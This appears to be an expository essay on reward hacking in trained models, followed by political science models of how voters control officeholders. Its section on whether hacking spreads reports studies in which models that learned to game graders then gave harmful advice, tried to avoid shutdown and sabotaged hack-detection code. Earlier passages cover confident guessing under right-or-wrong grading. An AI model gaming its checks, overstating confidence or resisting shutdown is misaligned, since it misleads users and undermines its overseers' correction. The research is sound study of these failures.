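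Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is almost unavoidable when an agent can choose any probabilities for its actions. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two of these sums rank policies differently, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. The problem remains even among nearly optimal policies. But when the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

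The paper describes its definition as arguably too strict. The definition counts any harmful change that exists, whether or not training would find it. It also counts behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change, which training on dishes would be very unlikely to discover.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead compare the trained policy with a base policy. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and say that reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earned. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and calls it less strict. If the ambitious assistant learns to produce only adequate papers, its value falls from 0.9 to 0.5, which counts as hacking. If a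 poor assistant learns the same habit and improves from 0.4 to 0.5, that doesn't count, even though a finer reward might have taken it to 0.9.

### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

Many tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns none. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever the model has any chance of being right, even if it picks a stranger's birthday at random.

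In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why confident falsehoods survive training meant to reduce them. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that admits uncertainty and one that always guesses. The guessing model scores higher on most current benchmarks, so developers who optimise for those benchmarks favour it. As an illustration, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

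In their account, pre-training also causes models to invent answers. If 20% of the birthdays in the pre-training text appear exactly once, their theory predicts that the pre-trained model will invent answers for at least about 20% of birthday facts. Later training could teach the model to abstain on those questions, but right-or-wrong grading doesn't reward abstaining.

A penalty for wrong answers can make guessing worthwhile only when the guess is likely enough to be right. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer loses *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. Setting *c* = *t*/(1 − *t*) makes this average positive only when *p* is above *t*.

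| Confidence needed to answer | Points lost for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

Cursor's reward for code suggestions applies the same rule with a threshold of 25%.

Human approval can encourage guessing more strongly than a test does. Suppose the office assistant can't find this year's budget figure. If it leaves a gap and explains why, the user may reject the papers as incomplete. If it copies last year's figure, a user who catches half of such mistakes will accept the papers half the time.

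Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence along with each answer. If *q* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*y* − (*q* − *y*)².

For an answer with a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, and that reward is *p*². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if the model reports 30% confidence, but −0.4 if it reports 100%.

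A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence, but it can give an answer that is certain to be wrong a higher reward than a plausible one. An answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of 0%, earns 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, with a stated confidence of 50%, earns about −0.19 on average.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B with questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

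| Model | Accuracy on the trained task | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward including confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with right-or-wrong rewards answered 37% of the questions on the trained task incorrectly and had a calibration error of 0.37, as it would if it claimed near-certainty every time. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On maths, including confidence in the reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

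The method barely reduced accuracy, but it worked less well on unfamiliar tests and depends on a reliable answer key. If human verdicts replaced the answer key, the model would learn to predict whether users will accept its work instead of whether the work is correct. If 20% of jobs contain a mistake and users catch half of those mistakes, a model that can't tell the jobs apart would learn to report 90% confidence in work that is right only 80% of the time.

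### Over-optimising a reward model

Optimising a proxy reward can improve the true reward early in training but reduce it later. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which both rewards rose until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

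They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. One method was best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The true score then followed the curve

*d*(α − β*d*),

where α describes the early gain and β the later loss. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the score peaks at *d* = 2, or about 150 answers per question, and returns to its starting value at *d* = 4, or about 24 million. For reinforcement learning, the curve was *d*(α − β log *d*). Larger reward models and more training data generally improved the result. The experiment can't show how quickly real human approval would diverge from the proxy, because both the proxy and the "true" score came from models.

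Later methods delayed the decline but did not remove it in general. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and optimised a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest score. This nearly eliminated the decline for best-of-*n* sampling in a setup like Gao's. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles still left some reward hacking, because the models in an ensemble can share errors. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) observed similar declines in DPO and related methods, so training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid them.

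### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a proxy would have to reveal about the designer's preferences to withstand unlimited optimisation. In their model, the agent receives a fixed proxy that judges only outcomes, learns everything about its environment, and chooses the policy with the highest proxy reward. They prove that if the average true reward is to reach a safety threshold *V*, the proxy must carry at least

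(1/*p*) · *D*(*V* ‖ *v*)

bits of information about the true reward. Here *v* is slightly above the value of optimising a reward unrelated to the designer's preferences. *D* is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that comes up heads with probability *V* and one with probability *v*. For each outcome, *p* considers how likely a capable agent would be to achieve it, averaged over possible environments, and takes the highest figure for any outcome.

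If *V* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.001, *D* is about 4 bits. If the most achievable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance on average, the proxy needs about 4 million bits. That would take at least 4 million verdicts from users who accept half of all jobs, or over 8 million from users who accept 90%.

The factor 1/*p* appears because the agent may be unable to achieve a given safe outcome, so the proxy must in effect list enough safe outcomes to include one it can achieve. For a coding agent, an outcome is a full history of future prompts, data and logs, which Marklund and colleagues suggest might take terabytes to specify. They estimate that the list could need millions or billions of entries.

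That estimate depends heavily on how preferences generalise. The basic theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a wrong figure spoils one meeting would reveal nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by allowing known groups of outcomes that share a reward. They argue that the bound stays large if all the outcomes in a group are possible in the same environments. But a broad group, such as every history in which the assistant sends nothing, may be possible in almost every environment. If *p* is close to 1, the bound falls to about 4 bits. People's preferences also have a lot of structure, some of which a pre-trained language model has already learned from text.

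The other premises may fail too. Developers can revise a proxy as they watch the agent, an approach the paper recommends studying. They can also reward actions directly instead of outcomes. And companies usually stop training early and deploy a fixed model, which doesn't explicitly search for the policy with the highest reward. The theorem therefore gives a reason to distrust a fixed proxy under very strong optimisation, but it doesn't show that current training methods produce catastrophe.

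Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however few bits are available, weaker agents can do better on average than they would without any information, if they optimise a suitable proxy by a limited amount. Like Gao's curves, this result supports moderate optimisation. But it guarantees only that a useful amount exists, and a developer who can't measure the true reward may not know when to stop.

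### Errors that do little harm

The information bound assumes that the agent finds the best policy for its proxy. Real training moves in small steps from a particular starting point, and Shang and colleagues show that some reward errors then matter very little. If an output's reward is below the current average, training usually makes that output less common, whether its reward is slightly or greatly too low. An error also has little effect if the policy almost never produces the affected output.

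In their theorem, the maximum permitted starting probability of the output shrinks exponentially with the length of training. If a reward model mistakenly gives a high score to some strange agenda, the mistake could therefore be harmless in a short training run but harmful in a longer one. This largely reconciles the result with the information bound, which concerns an optimiser that has already found every such mistake.

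Some reward errors even help training. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. If the model initially produces the mediocre answer much more often than the best one, training first shifts probability towards the mediocre answer, and it can stay there for an arbitrarily long time. Giving the mediocre answer a reward of −1 is inaccurate but prevents this. Similarly, users who reject adequate one-line agendas might get full ones sooner, provided the assistant already writes a full one occasionally.

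Shang and colleagues tested this idea by training Qwen3-1.7B to follow pairs of instructions, such as starting its answer with a verb. A partial-credit reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and an all-or-nothing reward gave one point only if the model followed both. When one instruction was much easier, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some other cases, such as Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, partial credit succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

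The theorems cover a simplified policy that answers a single question and receives exact average updates, so the experiments are better evidence about language models. The experiments also show how hard it is to judge a proxy before training with it. The researchers trained four language models with 13 different reward models and compared each reward model's accuracy at ranking answers with the improvement it produced. Ignoring errors that were probably harmless usually made accuracy a better predictor of improvement, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

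### Whether reward hacking spreads

A verdict also leaves open what an agent learns from a successful hack. A coding model that passes a test by cheating might learn only that trick, or it might become more willing to misbehave elsewhere.

Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, trained models to imitate over a thousand examples of gaming the grader on small, harmless tasks such as writing poems and simple functions. The models then exploited graders in new settings. GPT-4.1 also gave harmful advice and tried to avoid being shut down in test scenarios, although the training examples contained nothing like this. Because the models learned by imitation, the study doesn't show that a model would pick up the same habits by discovering hacks through reward.

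In *Natural Emergent Misalignment* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pre-trained model information about possible hacks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's own training programme. One hack made a program exit early so that the testing software recorded a pass. Once the model had learned to hack, it also cooperated with malicious users in tests and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations improved its behaviour in conversation, but some misconduct remained when it acted as an agent.

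The researchers made hacking more likely by describing the hacks and choosing tasks that allowed them. The experiment therefore shows that reward hacking can lead to other misconduct, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

How far the misconduct spread also depended on how the researchers presented the hacks. When the training instructions described hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) had reported a similar effect in models trained to write code with security flaws. Models trained to insert the flaws without telling the user later gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, but this did not happen when the user in the training examples asked for the same flawed code for a computer security class.

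## Electoral control: one vote to keep or replace

Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied models of elections in which voters can only keep or replace an officeholder, a verdict as coarse as the office user's click. Voters see how well things turned out but not how hard the officeholder worked, a problem economists call moral hazard. The officeholder knows the rule voters use to decide and chooses the response with the greatest personal benefit. These models therefore show how a self-interested, far-sighted agent behaves when one vote per term is the only reward or punishment.

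### Barro's spending limit

In *The Control of Politicians*, Barro (1973) modelled an officeholder who profits from public spending, for example through favours from overpaid contractors. Voters all want the same amount of spending and can see how much is spent. They set a limit and re-elect the officeholder only if spending stays within it.

Let *Y* be the income the officeholder could make in one term by spending without restraint, and *y* the income still available within the limit. Let *S* be the official salary and *w* the wage in another job. Let δ, which is below 1, be the officeholder's discount factor from one term to the next. Staying within the limit costs *Y* − *y* now, while losing office costs up to *Y* + *S* − *w* next term. The officeholder complies if

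*Y* − *y* ≤ δ(*Y* + *S* − *w*).

Voters want *y* to be as small as possible, so they set the limit where the two sides are equal:

*y* = (1 − δ)*Y* + δ(*w* − *S*).

If unrestrained spending would bring the officeholder 100, the salary matches the outside wage and δ is 0.9, voters have to allow the officeholder 10. If they allowed only 5, the officeholder would take the 100 and leave. Raising the salary by 5 reduces the amount voters have to allow to 5.5, because the officeholder would lose more by leaving. Barro concluded that the public will generally want to pay more than the minimum needed to attract candidates.

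The threat of defeat has no effect on an officeholder who is about to retire. Barro suggested that pensions or later party appointments could provide an incentive instead if they depended on good conduct in the last term. But when everyone knows which term is the last, voters have no reason to re-elect anyone for it. Officeholders then have no re-election to earn by behaving well in the term before it, and by the same reasoning voters lose control over every earlier term.

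In *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, Fouirnaies and Hall (2018) studied about 6,000 US state legislators and found that those barred by term limits from running again sponsored fewer bills, did less on committees and missed more votes. The change was largest among those who never sought any office again. They still did some of their work, so the hope of re-election can't have been their only motive.

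### Exactly enough or nothing

In Barro's model, voters can see what the officeholder does. *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) makes this information private to the incumbent. At the start of each term, the incumbent observes θ, a number for how favourable conditions are, and then chooses an effort level *a*. Voters see only the performance, *a*θ. When performance is poor, they can't tell whether conditions were bad or the incumbent made little effort.

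Holding office is worth *W* per term to the incumbent, and effort *a* reduces this payoff by φ(*a*), which is zero for no effort and increases with *a*. Voters re-elect the incumbent if performance reaches a threshold *K* and otherwise replace them with an identical politician. Campaign promises do not affect the vote, because every politician would behave the same way in office and nobody can enforce a promise.

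The incumbent needs effort *K*/θ to reach the bar. Effort beyond that is wasted because it doesn't change the vote. An incumbent who makes less effort still loses the election, and so would do better to make none. The best choice is therefore either *K*/θ or zero.

Let *V* be the value of starting the next term in office, and suppose that a defeated politician never returns. Meeting the bar is worth *W* − φ(*K*/θ) + δ*V*, and doing nothing is worth *W*. The incumbent therefore meets the bar only if

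φ(*K*/θ) ≤ δ*V*.

For example, suppose each unit of effort lowers the incumbent's payoff by 1, θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, office is worth 1 per term and δ is 0.9. Under Ferejohn's solution, voters should set a bar of about 0.52 in every term. Keeping office is then worth δ*V* ≈ 1.04, so the incumbent will exert up to that much effort to stay. All figures for this example are new calculations from the published formulas and don't appear in the papers.

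| State θ | Effort needed | What the incumbent does | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | Meets the bar | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | Meets the bar | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | Just meets the bar | 0.52 |
| 0.4 | 1.31 | Nothing | 0 |

Voters never get more than 0.52, even in perfect conditions, because the incumbent works hardest when conditions are barely good enough and works less as they improve.

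The choice between doing exactly enough and doing nothing is this sharp because the incumbent knows θ before acting and can meet the bar exactly. Ferejohn considered adding events the incumbent can't foresee but decided they would bring no further insight. They would make that choice less sharp, though, since a cautious incumbent might aim a little above the bar.

### Bars that are too high or too low

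Voters' average performance is the bar multiplied by the chance that the incumbent meets it. In the example this is

*K*(1 − *K*/δ*V*),

which is largest when *K* is half of δ*V*. If voters changed the bar for a single term and left all later bars at 0.52, the results would be as follows.

| Bar for this term | Chance of re-election | Average performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 0.30 | 71% | 0.21 |
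| 0.52 | 50% | 0.26 |
| 0.74 | 29% | 0.22 |
| 0.94 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 1.05 | 0% | 0 |

Voters get no more from a re-election bar of 0.94 than from one of 0.10. Incumbents nearly always clear the low bar, but they do very little to clear it. When the bar is high, they usually accept defeat and make no effort. Above 1.04, no state is good enough to make the effort worthwhile, so voters get nothing.

Even at the best bar for the term, voters dismiss half of all incumbents, and only those who faced poor conditions. Voters gain nothing by relaxing this harsh rule when they vote, because the term's results can no longer change and the replacement is identical to the incumbent. Any series of bars is therefore credible in this model.

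That argument would fail if some candidates were better than others, because voters would then care who held office next. Ignoring these differences is a large simplification, but effort does seem to matter in practice. *Electoral Accountability and Control in US Cities*, a study of recent mayoral elections in cities with two-term limits, attributes more of mayors' policy responsiveness to effort than to the selection of better mayors.

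### What office is worth

Incumbents will work harder to keep an office that is worth more, so voters can set a higher bar. The online appendix to a later comment on Ferejohn's article proves that voters' best result is proportional to the value of office, *W*, when effort has no maximum and each unit lowers the incumbent's payoff by 1. Doubling *W* doubles the bar and average performance, while the chance of re-election stays the same. Ferejohn also looked at a case where effort has a maximum. In that case, once politicians are working as hard as voters can demand, making office more valuable benefits only the politicians.

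Voters' control also depends on how much an incumbent loses by being defeated. In a pure two-party system, a party that loses office returns as soon as its rival is voted out. In the running example, this would lower Ferejohn's constant bar from about 0.52 to 0.34. Ferejohn concluded that voters have more control when there are many small parties, or when they never re-elect an individual who governed in a bad period. The later comment confirms part of this by proving that voters do better when defeat is final than when the loser has a small chance of returning.

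Politicians differ widely in how much they value office. *Career Concerns and the Dynamics of Electoral Accountability* (Iaryczower, Meirowitz and Lopez-Moctezuma) estimates that over a quarter of US senators are highly ideological, while a sizable number would make fairly large policy concessions to win votes. It finds only moderate accountability on average, because changes in a senator's position had little effect on voter support. Even an incumbent who badly wants to stay in office therefore has little reason to change position.

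### Why the bar should loosen

Ferejohn concluded that the best bar is the same in every term. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment also titled *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found a mistake in the proof. Ferejohn chose each term's bar by its effect on performance in that term alone. But a strict bar in term 5 also makes being in office then less attractive, so incumbents in terms 1 to 4 have less reason to work.

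Suppose voters start from Ferejohn's bar and lower it slightly in term 5. Performance in term 5 hardly changes, because the bar was already at its best level for that term and small changes around that level have little effect. Effort in every earlier term increases, because surviving until term 5 is now worth more. Voters therefore gain overall. This doesn't apply to the first term, which has no earlier terms to influence.

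In mathematical terms, voters maximise the discounted sum

*U* = Σ δᵗ *K*ₜ(1 − *F*(θₜ)),

where θₜ is the worst state in which the incumbent still meets the bar in term *t*, and *F*(θₜ) is the probability of a worse one. Ferejohn's calculation let *K*ₜ change only its own term of the sum. In fact it also changes θ in all earlier terms, through the value of staying in office. For the running example, the correct condition is

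1 − 2θₜ + *A*ₜ ln θₜ = 0,

with *A*₀ = 0 and *A*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − θₜ)*A*ₜ + θₜ². The number *A*ₜ captures the effect on earlier terms. It is zero at first, which gives Ferejohn's cutoff of 0.5. After that it is positive, and since ln θₜ is negative, the cutoff falls to 0.379, then 0.338, and eventually towards 0.318.

Gieczewski and Li also give a formula that converts these cutoffs into bars. With office worth 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it gives these results:

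| Term | Bar | Chance of re-election | Average performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferejohn's rule, every term | 0.52 | 50% | 0.26 |
| Corrected rule, first term | 0.59 | 50% | 0.30 |
| Second term | 0.47 | 62% | 0.29 |
| Third term | 0.42 | 66% | 0.28 |
| Fourth term | 0.41 | 68% | 0.28 |
| Long run | 0.40 | 68% | 0.27 |

Voters can set the first bar higher than Ferejohn's because the prospect of easier later terms makes office more valuable. The bar is lower in every later term, but incumbents meet it often enough to keep average performance above 0.26. The discounted total is about 2.78, roughly 6% more than the 2.61 under Ferejohn's rule.

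A constant bar of about 0.43 would achieve most of that gain, giving a total of about 2.75. In this example, Ferejohn's main error was therefore to make the bar too strict, and varying it over time adds only a little more.

Gieczewski and Li prove that a constant bar is never optimal when defeated politicians can't return. For the uniform example, they also prove that the optimal bar declines steadily, but they say the best path can be complex in general. The bar depends on the date, not the incumbent's seniority, so a newcomer who takes over in the fourth term faces a bar of 0.41, not 0.59.

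Voters would also be tempted to break the promise of leniency. By the fourth term, incumbents have already done the work that the promise motivated, and voters would gain by resetting the bar to 0.59 if politicians believed that the lower bars would still follow. But politicians who expected repeated resets would have no reason to work harder in the first place. Gieczewski and Li show that Ferejohn's constant bar is optimal in a different game, where voters can commit to a bar only for the coming term and must choose the same one whenever they face the same situation. They say that Barro's solution also needs this kind of one-term commitment.

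The falling bars make voters better off in Gieczewski and Li's model, although someone who observed only the bars might think that voters had tired of holding politicians to account. Gieczewski and Li compare the pattern to "democratic fatigue".

### Voters who judge only their own share

The cases so far have had one voter, or many who want the same thing. Ferejohn also considered an incumbent who can divide the results of a term among voters. Each voter cares only about his own share and decides how large it must be for him to vote to keep the incumbent. The incumbent needs a majority to stay in office.

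Suppose five voters each demand 10 units of local spending. The incumbent gives 10 to three of them and nothing to the other two. Either excluded voter would do better by demanding 9, because the incumbent would then include that voter and drop one who demands 10. The dropped voter can then demand 8. The undercutting continues until every demand is zero, and the incumbent wins re-election without providing any local spending.

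Ferejohn proves that this is the only equilibrium. Challengers can't prevent it by offering the voters more, because a challenger who wins has the same reason to do nothing.

Voters regain control if all five judge the incumbent by the total instead of their own shares. The incumbent can no longer win by satisfying a majority that demands little, and has to meet the voters' shared standard, just as with a single voter. Political scientists call this sociotropic voting, and Ferejohn thought his result might explain why voter surveys seem to find so much of it. Voters still have to agree on an index, and he acknowledged that they would disagree about which one is best. Politicians would also try to tempt groups of voters back to judging their own shares.

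The collapse depends on the incumbent being able to exclude some voters from a benefit. An incumbent can't supply clean air to three voters and withhold it from their two neighbours. The common index controls only the total benefit. An incumbent who produced 50 units and gave them all to one voter would pass as easily as one who gave 10 to each.

### Using the whole record

Voters in Ferejohn's model look only at the current term, whereas *Political accountability under moral hazard* (2025), by Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos, lets them use an incumbent's whole record. Its model is simpler in one respect, because conditions in each term are either good or hopeless. In a hopeless term, no amount of effort produces anything, and voters can't tell whether the conditions or the incumbent's laziness was responsible. Effort runs from 0 to 1. Each unit of effort lowers the incumbent's payoff by *c*,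 and each term in office raises it by 1.

If voters consider only the current term, their best rule is to dismiss anyone who fails. An incumbent in good conditions will then exert effort of δ/*c*, or full effort if δ is at least *c*. With full effort, voters already get the best possible result, so considering the incumbent's past record adds nothing. But if δ is smaller than *c*, voters can do better by rewarding past success with job security. Office isn't worth much when a single unlucky term can end any career. Protecting incumbents with good records makes it worth more, so newcomers work harder to earn that protection.

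Under the best rule, an incumbent becomes more secure with each success and less secure with each failure. Newcomers are among the most vulnerable and hardest-working politicians. Acharya and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the chance of good conditions is 80%, the cost is 0.9 and the discount factor is 0.85. Dismissing incumbents after every failure would produce effort of about 0.94 in terms with good conditions, while the best rule gets full effort from newcomers.

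Their formulas imply the following chances of surviving a failure in this example, again by new arithmetic:

| Successes in a row before the failure | Chance of keeping office |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 8 | 100% |

After 18 successes in a row, the incumbent has a job for life and stops working. Acharya and colleagues call this complete entrenchment and show that, whenever δ is below *c*, some politician eventually reaches it. From then on voters get nothing, but the prospect of permanent security made earlier incumbents work hard. Voters may therefore have held politicians to account even when the current incumbent can't lose.

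In the model, voters keep this promise because breaking it would lead to a future in which every politician does nothing and voters replace each one after one term. It is doubtful that real voters would keep it. Acharya and colleagues also examine voters who would abandon an arrangement once they could expect too little from it. The best rule then limits job security so that no politician gets a job for life, but careers otherwise follow much the same pattern.

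A fixed term limit is a poor way to impose that ceiling. With a limit of two terms, second-term politicians do nothing, and first-term politicians work no harder than under the best rule without a record. Voters get 1/(1 + δ) of what that rule gives them, or about 54% in the example. The real loss is probably smaller, because the legislators in Fouirnaies and Hall's study worked less when they reached a term limit but didn't stop working.

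Acharya and colleagues find that voters gain by being lenient later in exchange for effort now, and so do Gieczewski and Li. But the two results don't directly confirm each other, because one rule rewards a politician's own record and the other lowers the standard for everyone as time passes.

### Assumptions that could hold for a trained model

None of these works discusses machine learning, so any lesson for trained models rests on how well their assumptions fit.

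Users of an assistant face much the same information gap as voters. A user who receives the finished budget papers doesn't know whether the figures were easy to find or how carefully the assistant checked them. A developer can learn more than a voter can, because software can record every step, but only if someone examines the record.

The pass mark fits too, but an incumbent does exactly enough to meet it because he dislikes effort. Training gives a model a comparable incentive only if the developer builds a penalty for effort into the reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and every 1,000 tokens subtract 0.05. A correct answer of fewer than 20,000 tokens then earns more than giving up at once. Training therefore favours the shortest correct answer on easier problems and giving up at once on harder ones, which is Ferejohn's pattern.

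A standard set too high fails in both settings, but for different reasons. Ferejohn's incumbent knows how to meet it but decides the effort isn't worthwhile, while a model in training may never produce a passing answer to learn from.

The value of staying in office has no direct counterpart in ordinary training, because a rejection doesn't remove the model from its role. Some trained models may still take later consequences into account. For those that don't, the argument for loosening the bar doesn't apply, because easier grading on later jobs can't motivate an agent that considers only the present one.

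The assumption that the replacement is identical to the incumbent doesn't fit either. A company that withdraws a model usually has another it thinks is better, so it isn't indifferent between keeping the model and replacing it. The company can also make its rule credible more easily than voters can, because a training program applies the reward rule automatically, while voters have to carry out their threat at every election.

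The result for many voters depends on majority rule. If a developer trains the office assistant on the average verdict of all its users, every additional accept raises the reward, so the assistant loses reward if it ignores 49% of them. A reward based on the majority vote of five raters would recreate part of the problem, because an answer that pleases three of them gets the same reward as one that pleases all five. The raters' standards wouldn't necessarily fall to zero, though, since people paid to judge answers don't have to compete for a share of the benefits by lowering their standards.

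## Punishing bad performance and choosing good agents

A vote to replace an officeholder punishes them for the last term and decides who will govern in the next. Only the punishment matters in Ferejohn's model, but if some politicians are better than others, voters may want to keep someone they had threatened to dismiss. Political scientists use "sanctioning" to mean voting to encourage good behaviour, and "selection" to mean voting to keep good politicians and remove bad ones.

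### Why voters may not carry out a threat

Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, concluded that elections are better understood as a way to select good politicians than as a way to punish poor performance. The argument rests on four premises:

- Politicians differ in ways that affect how well they will govern, such as skill or honesty.
- Voters learn something about these differences before they vote.
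- The vote can't change the term that has just ended, only the next one.
- Voters can't bind themselves in advance, so on election day they choose whoever they expect to do better.

Suppose voters warn a mayor that they will dismiss her if she overspends, and she overspends. Based on the rest of her record, they still think there is a 70% chance that she is competent, compared with 50% for her challenger. If a competent mayor is worth 10 to them over the next term and an incompetent one 4, they can expect 8.2 from the incumbent and 7 from the challenger. Dismissing her would leave them 1.2 worse off on average, so they keep her, and a mayor who foresees this has no reason to fear the warning.

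By the same reasoning, voters can't promise to keep a politician who worked hard but proved unsuited to the job. Even a small difference in what voters expect from the two candidates removes the indifference that made threats credible in Ferejohn's model. Politicians may still work hard to look capable, but how well they must perform to be re-elected then depends on what voters infer from the results, not on a standard voters choose.

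Fearon's definition of accountability also covers employees and chief executives. A developer deciding whether to discard a trained model faces a similar choice, although Fearon doesn't make that comparison.

In *Accountability and representation in repeated elections with uncertain policy constraints*, Meirowitz (2003) disputes the conclusion with a model of two permanent parties. One party wants as much security as possible and the other as much privacy, while voters want some of each. The governing party knows how much privacy must be given up for each gain in security, but voters never find out. Voters do best when they set different standards for the two parties, so that they expect equally good government from either. They are then indifferent again, so they can carry out their threats. They also do better than if they always elected the party closer to their views.

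Under fixed standards this control is only partial, because a party sometimes prefers to follow its own agenda and lose office. If voters can make the chance of re-election vary with policy, and office is valuable enough, control can be complete. The model shows that the threat of losing office can still work when politicians differ. But this is hard for voters, who have to agree on a separate standard for each party without knowing what was possible.

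### When punishment and selection agree

Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2019) argue in *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability* that Fearon's conflict largely disappears if politicians differ mainly in whether they need incentives. In their model, good governors always work hard, while bad ones work hard only if it helps them stay in office. Poor results suggest that the governor is bad, so forward-looking voters want to replace them, which is also what punishing them would require.

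For example, suppose half of all mayors are good, and a term succeeds 80% of the time if the mayor works hard and 30% of the time otherwise. What voters learn from the result depends on how many bad mayors work hard to win re-election.

| Bad mayors who work hard | Chance of a successful term | Chance the mayor is good after a success | Chance the mayor is good after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
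| None | 55% | 73% | 22% |
| Half | 68% | 59% | 31% |
| All | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Voters who replace mayors after failures are choosing well in the top two rows and lose nothing in the bottom one. But bad mayors are harder to identify when they behave better, which Aruoba and colleagues call mimicking. If every bad mayor works hard, the first term is as good as possible, but voters learn nothing from it about whom to re-elect.

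The two purposes can still conflict when an incumbent has a strong reputation. If no bad mayors work hard and voters are 90% sure that their mayor is good, a failed term lowers that figure to 72%. A newcomer would have only a 50% chance of being good, so voters keep the incumbent. A bad mayor with this reputation can therefore neglect the job for a term and still be re-elected.

### When effort hides ability

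*Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) shows that incentives can hide politicians' ability even when the less able aren't mimicking the more able. In its model, incumbents don't know their own ability, so able and less able politicians make the same effort. Voters see only the result, which depends on effort, ability and luck. How much they can learn about ability depends on whether effort increases or reduces the effect of ability on the result.

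Suppose half of all mayors are able, and public services score as follows before luck adds or subtracts one point with equal probability.

| Effort | Able mayor | Less able mayor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Moderate | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Full | 23 | 21 | 2 |

There are two terms with an election between them, and the winner makes no effort in the second term. With moderate effort in the first term, an able mayor achieves a service level of 23 or 21 and a less able one 19 or 17, so voters can always tell them apart. They keep the able mayors and replace the others with newcomers, half of whom are able, so the next mayor is able 75% of the time. The average service level is 20 in the first term and 15 in the second.

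If a higher salary persuades mayors to make full effort, an able mayor scores 24 or 22 and a less able one 22 or 20. Half of all results are 22, and voters can't tell from a 22 whether the mayor is able. The chance of an able mayor in the second term therefore falls to 62.5%. Average services rise to 22 in the first term but fall to 12.5 in the second. The total drops from 35 to 34.5, so voters are worse off even though the mayor worked harder.

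This happens because effort and ability are substitutes here: extra effort helps the less able mayor more. If extra effort helps the able mayor more, the two are complements, and stronger incentives improve both performance in the first term and the choice of who governs next. Ashworth and colleagues illustrate both cases with a politician's relationship with the civil service. Effort spent designing a reform achieves more for a politician whom officials are willing to help, while effort spent checking up on officials achieves more for one whom they would otherwise ignore.

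The loss can be small. In Ashworth and colleagues' example, doubling the value of office lowers voters' total by 0.3%, from about 63.70 to 63.51. They also prove that stronger incentives benefit voters overall when nearly all politicians are of the same type, because voters then have little to gain from choosing between them.

The model also implies that politicians may be working hard even when voters set a lenient standard. Harder work usually raises the result that voters require, but it also changes how much voters can learn from each result, and the second effect can outweigh the first. Politicians in two societies with identical institutions may settle on different levels of effort, because the standard depends on the effort that voters expect.

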